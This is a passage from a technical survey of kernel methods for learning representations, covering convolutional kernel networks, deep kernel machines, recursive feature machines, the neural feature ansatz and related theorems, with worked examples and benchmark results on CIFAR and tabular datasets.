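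Kernels have done better on scientific data, where good architectures and augmentation methods are less established. Adlam and colleagues used a kernel to predict how mutations affect the shell protein of a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They computed the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects on six splits of the data into training and test sets. The kernel beat the best earlier result on three splits, with correlations of 0.84 against 0.75 on one and 0.64 against 0.48 on another, and fell short by 0.03 to 0.05 on the other three.

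They also predicted the results of 128 laboratory tests on small molecules, after training on 350,000 molecules. The kernel of a simple graph network, which passes information between bonded atoms, had an average precision of 0.265. Two standard trained graph networks had scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method at the time had scored 0.301.

Another use is dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples. Kernel regression suits this task because an explicit formula gives its predictions in terms of the training examples, so one can adjust the synthetic examples to reduce the error without training a network each time.

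## Deep kernels with layers that learn

The best fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points below a trained network. Researchers have tried to close this gap with two kinds of deep kernel whose intermediate layers are fitted to data. In each layer, convolutional kernel networks learn a small set of reference patches, and deep kernel machines learn a table of similarities.

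### A kernel for patches

Convolutional kernel networks start from a kernel that compares two image patches x and x′:

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ κ(u), with κ(u) = e^(α(u−1))

Here u is the cosine of the angle between the patches, and α sets how quickly the similarity falls as the angle grows. For patches of length 1, the formula is the Gaussian kernel. The factors ‖x‖ and ‖x′‖ make the similarity proportional to each patch's contrast.

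*Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues, 2014) compares two images by adding up the similarities of all pairs of patches, giving more weight to pairs at nearby positions. Repeating the construction on the resulting features produces a multilayer kernel. Computing this kernel exactly is infeasible even for about 10,000 images, so Mairal and colleagues approximated the Gaussian kernel with a short list of features, each measuring how close a patch is to a learned point. They chose the points to reproduce the exact kernel values on 300,000 random pairs of patches.

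When they did this for whitened patches of natural images, starting from random noise, 197 of the 256 learned points became small oriented stripes. Olshausen and Field had obtained similar patterns by optimizing for sparse codes that reconstruct the image. The 2014 objective includes neither sparsity nor reconstruction, so more than one learning principle can produce such patterns. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on the features reached 78.3% accuracy, or 82.2% when combined with a second network that processes brightness gradients.

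### Projection onto anchor points

Mairal (2016), in *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, replaced this approximation with a variant of the Nyström method, which approximates a large kernel problem through a small number of reference points. Let φ(x) be the infinitely long feature list of a patch x. The method picks p anchor patches z₁ to z_p of length 1 and replaces φ(x) with the closest weighted sum of φ(z₁) to φ(z_p). If the anchors are the columns of a matrix Z, p numbers describe this projection:

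ψ(x) = ‖x‖ κ(ZᵀZ)^(−1/2) κ(Zᵀx / ‖x‖)

where κ acts on each entry separately. Take two patches of length 1 at an angle of 60°, with α = 1. Their exact similarity is 0.607. With a single anchor halfway between them, the inner product of the two projections is 0.765. With two anchors, each 15° from one of the patches, it is 0.589, and using the patches themselves as anchors gives the exact value. The matrix κ(ZᵀZ)^(−1/2) corrects for anchors that resemble each other. Without it, the second result would be 1.44, because the two similar anchors would count the same information twice.

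A layer of the network consists of these steps:

1. Take the inner product of every patch with every anchor, which is an ordinary convolution, and divide by the length of the patch.
2. Apply κ to each result. With α = 4, cosines of 1, 0.5 and 0 become 1, 0.14 and 0.02, so κ acts much like a smooth rectifier.
3. Multiply by κ(ZᵀZ)^(−1/2), which is a 1 × 1 convolution, and by the length of the patch.
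4. Average over neighbouring positions with Gaussian weights and keep only some of the positions.

The output is a smaller image with p channels, from which the next layer takes its patches. Projections and averages both stay in the kernel's feature space, so the next layer's kernel compares points in that space. The network therefore approximates a multilayer kernel and is also a convolutional network with an unusual parametrisation.

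### Training the anchors

Mairal's unsupervised method trains one layer at a time, clustering random patches with k-means and using the cluster centres as anchors. This raised the accuracy of the 2014 architecture from 78.3% to 80.7% and made training about 100 times faster. A two-layer network with 1,024 anchors in the first layer and 16,384 in the second reached 85.8%, close to what SimplePatch later achieved with one layer of random patches.

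When labels are available, backpropagation adjusts the anchors of all layers to reduce the classification loss, starting from the k-means solution. Training alternates between two steps. The first fits the linear classifier with the anchors fixed, which is a convex problem. The second moves the anchors by gradient descent with the classifier fixed, then rescales them to length 1.

A nine-layer network with 512 anchors per layer reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra training images, the third-best result among the six methods in Mairal's comparison (the best had 92.4%). With 128 anchors per layer, it reached 88.1%. Inria's page for the released code, *Convolutional Kernel Network*, reports 90.5% for a 14-layer version in Matlab but 88.5% for the same model in TensorFlow, and the developers could not explain the difference. *Kernel-based Translations of Convolutional Networks* (Jones,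 Roulet and Harchaoui, 2019) converts several well-known convolutional networks into kernel networks and reports that the two versions performed about equally well.

Supervised training changes which part of the patch kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space each layer keeps, but leaves the kernel's formula the same. The first-layer anchors are patches that a person can look at, but an anchor in the fifth layer is a pattern of 512-channel vectors, as hard to describe as a filter in an ordinary network.

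### Stability to deformation

The kernel makes it possible to prove things about the network. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, proved a bound like Mallat's for the scattering transform. For an image x and its deformed version x_τ, with the same limit on stretching, the representation Φ after n layers satisfies

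‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ( C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖ + (C₂/σₙ) ‖τ‖ ) ‖x‖

where ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement, ‖∇τ‖ the strongest local stretch and σₙ the width of the last averaging window. For α up to 1, none of the three operations in a layer (cutting out patches, applying the kernel's feature map and averaging) can increase the distance between two images. The feature map also treats each position separately, so it makes no difference whether one applies it before or after the deformation. Only patches and averages interact with the deformation. Each layer adds an error proportional to the stretch, and the last average adds an error proportional to the displacement.

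Mallat's bound contains a further term for how abruptly the stretch changes from place to place. The new bound has no such term, but it applies only to images without arbitrarily fine detail, and it slowly weakens as the detail gets finer, because more layers are then needed to reach the same window width.

For images, the constant C₁ grows with the cube of the patch size. Smaller patches need more layers, but the number of layers grows only logarithmically, so smaller patches still give the better bound. Counting both effects, the estimated constant is about seven times as large for 7 × 7 patches as for 3 × 3 patches, which fits the preference for small filters in modern networks. The full kernel representation loses no information about the image, as long as each layer skips no more positions than a patch covers.

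Projection onto anchors discards information but cannot increase distances either, so the bound also covers convolutional kernel networks, for any learned anchors. The condition on α is more of a problem, because each layer multiplies the bound by √α when α is above 1. Mairal's CIFAR-10 network has α = 4 in all nine layers, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. Bietti and Mairal note that values above 1 usually improve classification accuracy.

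They also measured distances between handwritten digits under a two-layer kernel. Each digit was closest to slightly deformed copies of itself, then to other examples of the same digit, and farthest from different digits. Distances grew almost in proportion to the size of the deformation, and larger patches made the representation less stable, as the theorem predicts.

### The norm of a function

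A kernel also defines a measure of complexity for every function that is linear in its features. The norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces f. For the kernel with features (1, x, x²), the function x² has weights (0, 0, 1) and norm 1, and 10x² has norm 10. For any two images,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖

If the representation is stable and ‖f‖ is small, the prediction is stable too. The same norm also helps bound the error rate on new images. With N training images, this rate is at most the fraction of training images that f misclassifies or classifies with a margin below γ, plus a term proportional to ‖f‖/(γ√N) and a small term that allows for an unrepresentative sample. A classifier with half the norm gets the same guarantee from about a quarter of the images. Telling apart two nearly identical images with different labels requires a large norm, so such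 tasks need more data.

Bietti and Mairal showed that ordinary convolutional networks with certain smooth activation functions are also linear functions of the kernel's features, with a norm bounded in terms of the sizes of their filters. The rectifier is not smooth enough for this result, so for networks that use it they proved only the stability bound, in which the product of the layers' largest amplification factors replaces the norm.

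This norm is hard to keep small when training an ordinary network. Tiny changes to the pixels can alter the network's predictions, which suggests that the norm is large. In a convolutional kernel network, the weights of the last layer bound the norm, and a standard penalty keeps them small. The generalisation bound assumes a kernel chosen without the labels, so it no longer follows directly once the labels have shaped the anchors, although the stability guarantee still holds.

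### Gram matrices instead of weights

Deep kernel machines start from the infinitely wide networks of the last section. Suppose a layer computes N features for each of P inputs, and F is the table of these features, with one row per input. Its Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ / N

The next layer's kernel often depends on the features only through G. The squared distance between inputs i and j, for example, is Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼⱼ, which is all that a Gaussian kernel needs, and the formula for the rectifier also uses only lengths and inner products. One can therefore drop the features and pass Gram matrices from layer to layer. In an infinitely wide network, each one follows from the one before:

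G^ℓ = K(G^(ℓ−1))

where K applies the kernel formula. *Deep kernel processes* (2020) points out that such a chain has no free parameters, so it cannot learn a representation. The reason is that the evidence for G^ℓ = K(G^(ℓ−1)) grows with the number of features, while the evidence from the labels stays the same and eventually counts for nothing. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) increases the weight of the labels along with the width, so that both still matter in the limit. The Gram matrices then become parameters, chosen to maximise

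log P(Y | G^L) − Σ_ℓ ν_ℓ KL( N(0, G^ℓ) ‖ N(0, K(G^(ℓ−1))) )

The first term is the log-probability of the training labels Y, predicted by a Gaussian process whose covariance is the last Gram matrix. It is higher when images with the same label are similar in that matrix. The second term is a penalty for each layer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it is zero if G^ℓ equals the fixed kernel matrix. The number ν_ℓ sets the penalty's strength. If there are no labels, or if ν_ℓ is infinite, the model is the fixed kernel.

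In a one-layer example, two training images both have the label 1. The fixed kernel gives them a similarity of 0.5, and each image's similarity to itself stays at 1. Raising the learned similarity to 0.9 increases the log-probability of the labels by 0.83 and the divergence by 0.42. The best similarity is 0.74 when the divergence is weighted by ν = 2, and 0.55 when ν = 10. As the similarity approaches 1, the divergence and the log-probability grow without limit at the same rate, so the penalty keeps the two images distinct only if ν is greater than 1.

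### Inducing points

The full matrices are far too large for images. A convolutional kernel compares positions, not just images, so at full resolution the Gram matrix of the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 × 1,024 = 51.2 million rows. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, therefore use inducing points, a small number of artificial inputs that stand in for the training set. Each layer learns only the Gram matrix Gᵢᵢ of its inducing points. The similarities between image positions and inducing points follow from it:

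Gₜᵢ = Kₜᵢ Kᵢᵢ⁻¹ Gᵢᵢ

where Kₜᵢ and Kᵢᵢ are the corresponding blocks of the kernel matrix. If Gᵢᵢ equals Kᵢᵢ, this returns the fixed kernel, and any change to Gᵢᵢ carries over to all images. The cost grows linearly with the number of images and with the cube of the much smaller number of inducing points.

Whole images would be impractical as inducing points, since just ten of them give a matrix with 10,240 rows. Milsom and colleagues therefore use inducing points without spatial layout. A convolution needs patches, so they use a learned matrix C to mix the inducing points of the layer below into artificial 3 × 3 patches for each layer.

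These inducing points resemble the anchors of a convolutional kernel network. In that network, the kernel formula determines how similar two anchors are, whereas a deep kernel machine can also learn the similarities between its inducing points. Milsom and colleagues believe this flexibility explains why their model is more accurate than Mairal's.

### Accuracy on CIFAR

The first convolutional version copied the layout of a 20-layer ResNet, with up to 2,048 inducing points per layer. It reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after about 77 hours on one A100 GPU. More inducing points improved accuracy throughout. With at most 64 per layer, it was 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100.

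The next table shows the effect of the penalty in a smaller version of the model.

| Penalty strength ν | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Gram matrices fixed) | 53.7% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 89.8% | 65.9% |

Learning the Gram matrices raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by 36 points, but this gain overstates the value of learning them. An exact fixed kernel reaches up to 91.2%, so the 53.7% in the first row must largely reflect how poorly a few hundred inducing points approximate a fixed kernel. Comparing 91.2% with 92.7% is fairer, though those two models also differ in architecture and in how they treat the labels. The last row is surprising because accuracy did not fall without the penalty, even though nothing then ties a layer's learned matrix to the layer below. The probabilities the model assigned to test labels did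 get worse.

In *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024) then addressed overfitting by replacing each Gᵢᵢ during training with a random matrix from a Wishart distribution whose average is Gᵢᵢ. This matrix is distributed like the Gram matrix of γ random features with covariance Gᵢᵢ, so the method brings back the randomness of a finite-width network, and a smaller γ means more noise. They set γ to a quarter of the number of inducing points. In the largest layers γ is 512, and the noise changes a similarity of 1 by about 6%. They also added 0.1 to the diagonal, which they kept at test time while turning off the noise.

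They also switched to lower-precision arithmetic, which was roughly five times faster and allowed 1,200 passes over the data instead of 200. Rounding errors then often stopped the training, so they replaced the KL term with a simpler approximation, ½‖G⁻¹K − I‖², that penalises the same kind of deviation.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Log-probability of CIFAR-10 test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
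| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.7% | 72.1% | −0.65 |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | 94.5% | 75.3% | −0.36 |
| Same architecture as a network, trained with Adam | 94.6% | 74.1% | −1.30 |
| Same architecture as a network, trained with SGD | 95.4% | 79.4% | −0.21 |

The deep kernel machine matches the network when both are trained with Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, and its probabilities are more reliable. (On CIFAR-100, the network in the third row used AdamW, a variant of Adam.) A network trained with SGD, another common algorithm, remains ahead of the kernel machine by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. Training the kernel machine with SGD was less stable than with Adam.

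Milsom and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10. They ran each version four times, and some runs ended in a numerical error.

| Version | Accuracy | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 0 of 4 |
| Exact KL term | 94.5% | 1 of 4 |
| No random matrices | 93.7% | 2 of 4 |
| No random matrices, constant on the diagonal kept | 93.5% | 3 of 4 |
| Exact KL term and no random matrices | 93.3% | 3 of 4 |
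| 200 passes instead of 1,200 | 93.5% | 0 of 4 |
| No penalty (ν = 0) | – | 4 of 4 |

The random matrices add 0.8 points and the longer training adds 1.1. The approximate KL term does not improve accuracy, but it makes training more stable. With ν = 0.001, the penalty mainly protects against numerical failure.

Milsom and colleagues conclude that the lack of representation learning is increasingly likely to be the main reason that fixed infinite-width kernels perform worse than networks. Their model passes similarities between layers, as those kernels do, and beats the best of them by 3.3 points, which supports this conclusion. But the comparison is not a clean test, for the reasons given above.

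### How interpretable the learned matrices are

Each entry of a learned Gram matrix has an exact meaning: the similarity of two inducing points in one layer. Rotating the underlying features does not change the Gram matrix, so a model built from Gram matrices does not need the rainbow model's alignment step.

It is less clear what an inducing point represents. In the first layer, the points start out as patches of training images. In later layers, each one is a mixture of mixtures and doesn't correspond to any image. Milsom and colleagues analysed the learned matrices only for numerical stability. In a small two-class problem, the ratio of a matrix's largest to its smallest eigenvalue grew steadily during training, which suggests that the model stretches some directions of the representation much more than others. The random matrices slowed this growth but didn't prevent it. Nobody has yet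 matched these directions to visual patterns.

In this method, Gram matrices take the place of features and the matrices C work much like weights, although Milsom and colleagues describe it as having no weights or features. In the code, each C is a set of convolutional filters applied to the similarities. With 2,048 inducing points in two successive layers, C has about 38 million entries (9 × 2,048²), while the Gram matrix has only about 2 million distinct ones. The ResNet in the comparison has about as many parameters as the kernel machine. So most of what the model learns is in C, and the theory specifies how the model uses C but doesn't predict or explain the values that training finds.

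### Larger images and recent work

None of these experiments used ImageNet. Mairal tested his network on CIFAR-10, on house numbers and on enlarging photographs, where it was more accurate than most convolutional networks of the time. Milsom and colleagues say they left out high-resolution images because they lacked numerical tools such as fast low-precision arithmetic. The 2024 paper supplied some of these tools, but training is still slow. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes 260 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for the equivalent network, and the full training takes about 87 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images and positions, one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 91 hours with the same architecture.

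Several recent methods use a neural network to learn the kernel. In deep kernel learning (2016), a network transforms the inputs and a standard kernel compares the results. *Scalable Deep Basis Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses a network to compute a limited number of features and defines the kernel as their inner product, which keeps the Gaussian process fast. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) treats a similar design as low-rank Gram matrix estimation and proves that the estimate is statistically consistent, meaning it approaches the correct answer as the data grow. In these methods, the Gaussian process on top is well understood, but the features come from an ordinary network.

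*Solving Approximation Tasks with Greedy Deep Kernel Methods* (2025) builds a deep kernel by alternating trained matrices with layers of kernel functions. It trains this model by predicting each example in a batch from the others, then treats the result as a fixed kernel and builds the final approximation step by step. The method is designed for function approximation problems rather than photographs.

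## Kernels that learn which input directions matter: recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine has a single layer and learns one matrix, which sets how much each direction of the input counts when the kernel compares two examples. Deep kernel machines instead learn tables of similarities between layers. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced recursive feature machines in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) and proposed that ordinary networks learn the same matrix. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2024.

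### The average gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly a prediction f(x) reacts to a small change in each input. The average gradient outer product combines these lists over n examples:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the reactions to inputs j and k.

The function f(x) = x₁² with three inputs has gradient (2x₁, 0, 0). For three examples with x₁ = 1, −1 and 2, the first entry of the gradient is 2, −2 and 4, and the average square is 8. M therefore has an 8 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else, so it gives weight only to the first direction. The same would happen with a thousand inputs. Averaging the gradients themselves would not work reliably, because gradients with opposite signs cancel, as those at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 do.

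The relevant direction can also combine several inputs. For f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², both entries of the gradient are 2(x₁ + x₂), so all four entries of M are equal. The only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 1)/√2, which is the direction the function depends on.

### The algorithm

Radhakrishnan and colleagues start from the Laplace kernel and measure distances with M:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

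1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit kernel regression to the training labels.
3. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted function and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

Using M in the kernel is equivalent to multiplying every input by M^(1/2) and keeping the kernel fixed. The algorithm needs no backpropagation through layers, because each fit solves a linear system and the gradient of the kernel has a formula.

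In a small example of this effect, the true function is again x₁², there are two inputs, and the kernel (xᵀMz)² gives quadratic predictions. The training set contains only the points (2, 1) with label 4 and (1, 1) with label 1. Two examples cannot determine the three coefficients of a quadratic function, so kernel regression picks the one with the smallest norm that fits both. The gradients of this first fit give an M with 9.80 and 0.03 on the diagonal and 0.30 off it, which the second fit uses.

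| | Coefficient of x₁² | Coefficient of x₁x₂ | Coefficient of x₂² | Prediction for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.895 | 0.316 | −0.211 | −0.05 |
| Second fit | 0.9995 | 0.0015 | −0.0010 | 0.995 |
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both fits reproduce the two training labels exactly, but only the second predicts well elsewhere. The first fit already depended mostly on x₁, and the reweighting penalized any dependence on x₂.

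The algorithm can only amplify differences between input directions that are already present in the first fit. If the training points are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 1, the first fit is ½x₁² + ½x₂². The M computed from this fit is the identity matrix, so further rounds change nothing.

### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer, to be checked afterward. The neural feature ansatz is that, for the weights W of any layer in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. Later versions allow a power of this outer product, usually the square root.

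Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and compared the two matrices in every layer. The median correlation was above 0.85. For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97. The correlation was lower for wider networks and for larger starting weights, as expected if the ansatz describes feature learning, since both conditions bring a network closer to the lazy regime. The setup of the main experiments somewhat favoured the ansatz, because the first layer's weights started near zero and the researchers subtracted the starting weights before comparing the matrices.

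The simplest case in which the ansatz provably holds is a network trained on one example x, where only the first layer B is updated, starting from zero. Each gradient step adds a matrix of the form u xᵀ, so B always has the form v xᵀ, and BᵀB is a multiple of x xᵀ. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is Bᵀ times another vector, so it is a multiple of x, and its outer product with itself is also a multiple of x xᵀ.

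A more general theorem covers deep rectifier networks with any number of examples, but it assumes Gaussian inputs and random, infinitely wide layers above the layer being studied. The two matrices then agree for any weights W, trained or not, so the theorem does not explain why training would produce useful weights.

Part of the agreement follows from the chain rule. The gradient at a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient at its output, so the average gradient outer product at the input equals WᵀKW, where K is the average gradient outer product at the output. Both WᵀW and WᵀKW are therefore zero along any input direction that W ignores. Otherwise, how closely they agree depends on K. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al.) traces the correlation to an alignment between W and output-side quantities like K. Gradient descent produces this alignment as it changes the weights, and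 the paper proves that it occurs in specific high-dimensional settings.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, object that the ansatz has no derivation from first principles, so nobody can tell when it will fail. They start from the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero when training has converged. Let h(xᵢ) be the input to a layer for example i, let ℓᵢ be the loss on that example, and suppose training includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖². Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

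λW + (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Wh)) h(xᵢ)ᵀ = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left turns the derivative at the layer's output into the gradient ∇ₕℓᵢ at its input, and rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ

For example, let the model be f(x) = wx, with one training example x = 1, label 1, half the squared error as the loss and λ = 0.1. The best weight is 1/1.1 = 0.909, so w² = 0.826. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (0.909 − 1) × 0.909 = −0.0826, and dividing it by −λ gives 0.826, which equals w².

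A later version of the paper, *FACT* by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, compares both formulas with the first-layer weights of trained networks.

| Training data | Correlation with the theorem's matrix | Correlation with the ansatz (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.722 |

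The theorem's correlations fall short of 1 because the researchers stopped training slightly before exact convergence.

*FACT* also gives an example in which the ansatz fails. The network has two layers and squares the outputs of the first. The label is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every input is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the average gradient outer product is concentrated on the first two coordinates. About one input in 100,000 is a random point at which x₃ and x₄ vary. To fit these points, the network needs much larger weights on the last two coordinates, since the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times as large. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the average gradient outer product was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the theorem's matrix. The example is artificial, but it shows that the ansatz can fail because an average over the training data gives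 little weight to rare inputs, which the network's weights must still fit.

Another problem is the power in the ansatz, which is a square root. Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that for networks without nonlinear functions the power should be 1/L, where L is the number of layers, so the square root is right only for two layers. Weight decay spreads the amplification equally across the layers, so an overall amplification of 16 takes a factor of 4 in each of two layers but only 2 in each of four.

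The theorem requires weight decay, and its matrix correlates poorly with the weights until near the end of training, when the correlation rises sharply. It also holds at any point where the gradient is zero, including bad solutions, so it can be used to check a finished network but doesn't explain how the features arose. The ansatz is less exact but also describes networks before convergence.

When the kernel depends only on inner products, the theorem's matrix and the average gradient outer product are weighted sums over the same pairs of training examples and differ only in the weights. On a modular arithmetic task, the two sets of weights were almost exactly proportional. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also ran the recursive algorithm with the theorem's matrix in place of the average gradient outer product. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2% with the theorem's matrix, 85.1%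 with the ansatz's, and 83.7% with a fixed kernel. The good results of recursive feature machines are therefore weak evidence for the ansatz in particular.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Recursive feature machines suit tabular data because each column has its own meaning and many columns are irrelevant. On the 121 classification datasets, the recursive feature machine of Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged 85.4% accuracy. A random forest, the best of 179 methods in a 2014 comparison, averaged 82.0%, and neural networks averaged 79.4%. The fixed Laplace kernel already reached 83.8%, so learning M contributed 1.6 points of the method's 3.4-point lead over the random forest. The recursive feature machine took 40 minutes to run on all the datasets, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks.

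A single M for all the data cannot express that different columns matter for different rows. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, therefore combined the method with a decision tree:

1. Fit a kernel to a random sample of the data, compute M, and take its top eigenvector v.
2. Compute v · x for every row and split the data at the median.
3. Repeat in both halves until no part has more than 60,000 rows.
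4. Run a separate recursive feature machine in each part, for at most about ten rounds, and keep the round with the lowest validation error.

In one synthetic test, the label depended on columns 1, 3 and 5 when column 0 was positive and on columns 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. xRFM split on column 0 and then found the right three columns in each half, whereas a single matrix would mark all seven columns as relevant. The tree also makes large datasets practical, because training time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows. The researchers also tuned the shape of the kernel and let the method use only the diagonal of M when that worked better.

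The next table shows results on 100 regression datasets from the TALENT benchmark. An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average label.

| Method | Kind | Typical error | Share of datasets on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | Kernel with learned M | 0.311 | 20% |
| TabPFN-v2 | Transformer pretrained for tables | 0.323 | 20% |
| RealMLP | Tuned neural network | 0.329 | 8% |
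| CatBoost | Boosted decision trees | 0.336 | 7% |
| XGBoost | Boosted decision trees | 0.355 | 2% |
| Laplace kernel | Fixed kernel | 0.373 | 3% |
| Standard neural network | Fully connected network | 0.418 | 1% |

xRFM had the lowest error of the 32 methods in the comparison. Its lead over TabPFN-v2 is hard to interpret, since the benchmark's code gave TabPFN-v2 at most 10,000 rows of each dataset, while some datasets had up to 100,000. On the benchmark's 200 classification datasets, xRFM ranked third. On TabArena-Lite, which uses stronger baselines and more careful validation, it was among the top three methods for regression and competitive but not leading for classification. On 17 datasets with 70,000 to 500,000 rows, it was best on the regression tasks and second on the classification tasks.

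### Images

A matrix M for whole images assigns a weight to every pixel position, so it works best when objects always appear in the same place. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the top eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector from the first layer of a trained network.

In 2023 Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin extended the approach to convolutional networks. Their version takes gradients with respect to image patches and uses one matrix for all positions. This matrix has 27 × 27 entries for a 3 × 3 colour patch, compared with 3,072 × 3,072 for a whole CIFAR-10 image. According to Boix-Adsera and colleagues, the ansatz also holds empirically for convolutional networks and transformers.

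### Grokking without a neural network

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data well. It became known from transformers that learned modular arithmetic. They reached full training accuracy early, but their test accuracy stayed no better than random guessing, sometimes for thousands more steps, before rising to nearly 100%.

Neil Mallinar and colleagues reported in 2025 that recursive feature machines do the same. One task is to predict (a + b) mod 61 from a and b, with half of the 61² = 3,721 pairs used for training. Each number is encoded as a list of 61 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the inputs contain no information about which numbers are close together. The kernel fits the training labels in the first round, but test accuracy reaches 100% only after many rounds. During these rounds, the matrix M develops blocks in which each row is a shifted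 copy of the row above. The kernel then treats 5 and 8 as related in the same way as 20 and 23, which is the structure that modular addition requires.

The model fits the training labels perfectly throughout, so the training loss does not reflect the progress in M. Grokking therefore requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent, and in this case gradual feature learning explains the delay.

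In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) found that this success depends on which pairs are missing from the training set. When they trained on all pairs with a ≠ b, about 98% of the data, and tested on the 61 pairs of the form (a, a), accuracy was 0%. When they then moved one randomly chosen pair from the training set to the test set, accuracy rose to 98%.

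The explanation involves a symmetry of addition, which is that swapping a and b does not change the sum. In the first experiment, the training set contained (b, a) for every (a, b), so the swap left it unchanged, and the test set consisted of exactly the pairs with a = b. Removing a single pair breaks this symmetry. When the researchers instead removed pairs together with their mirror images, the symmetry remained and accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they removed. Addition has 60 other symmetries of this kind, such as replacing (a, b) with (b − 1, a + 1), and each causes the same failure with its own test pairs.

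How much data must be removed from the training set depends on the kernel and the task. With the quadratic kernel, accuracy was 62% after the researchers removed 100 pairs and 91% after 200. For multiplication with a Gaussian kernel, removing 20 pairs was enough for 98%. A random split almost never has such a symmetry, so the failure is unlikely to occur by accident. The failure still shows that the method learns these tasks by picking up symmetries from the data, and that more training data can make it perform worse. The evidence is experimental, and Tomàs and colleagues do not prove that breaking the symmetry is always necessary.

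### Finding the directions before predicting well

The small example above doesn't explain why the first fit, which may be poor, should contain the right direction. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain this for multi-index models, where the label depends on d inputs only through a few weighted sums of them. The central subspace is the space spanned by the directions of these sums.

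Earlier theory shows that kernel regression with slightly more than dᵖ examples learns only the part of a target polynomial that has degree at most p. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average gradient outer product of this incomplete fit is close to that of the low-degree part alone. So if the low-degree part varies along every relevant direction, the top eigenvectors of this matrix recover the central subspace, even though the fit still predicts poorly.

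One of their test functions has a single relevant direction u. With z = u · x, it is the sum of z and a polynomial of degree 4 in z, and each term accounts for about half of the variance. To predict the label accurately, kernel regression needs about d⁴ examples, or 100 million for d = 100. To find u, the linear term is enough, and d^1.5 = 1,000 examples have the right order of magnitude. (These counts ignore constants.)

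The researchers also analysed the reweighting that follows, which stretches each relevant direction by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) relative to the irrelevant ones. Here κ measures how strongly the low-degree part varies along the weakest relevant direction, and η is a small constant that the algorithm adds to the diagonal of M. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is at least 3.3. The theory lets η shrink as d grows.

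Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the second fit needs fewer examples. In their experiments with d = 100, both the predictions and the estimated directions improved over five rounds. The theorem also assumes that each input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the function is a polynomial of fixed degree, and that no single coordinate accounts for too much of the central subspace.

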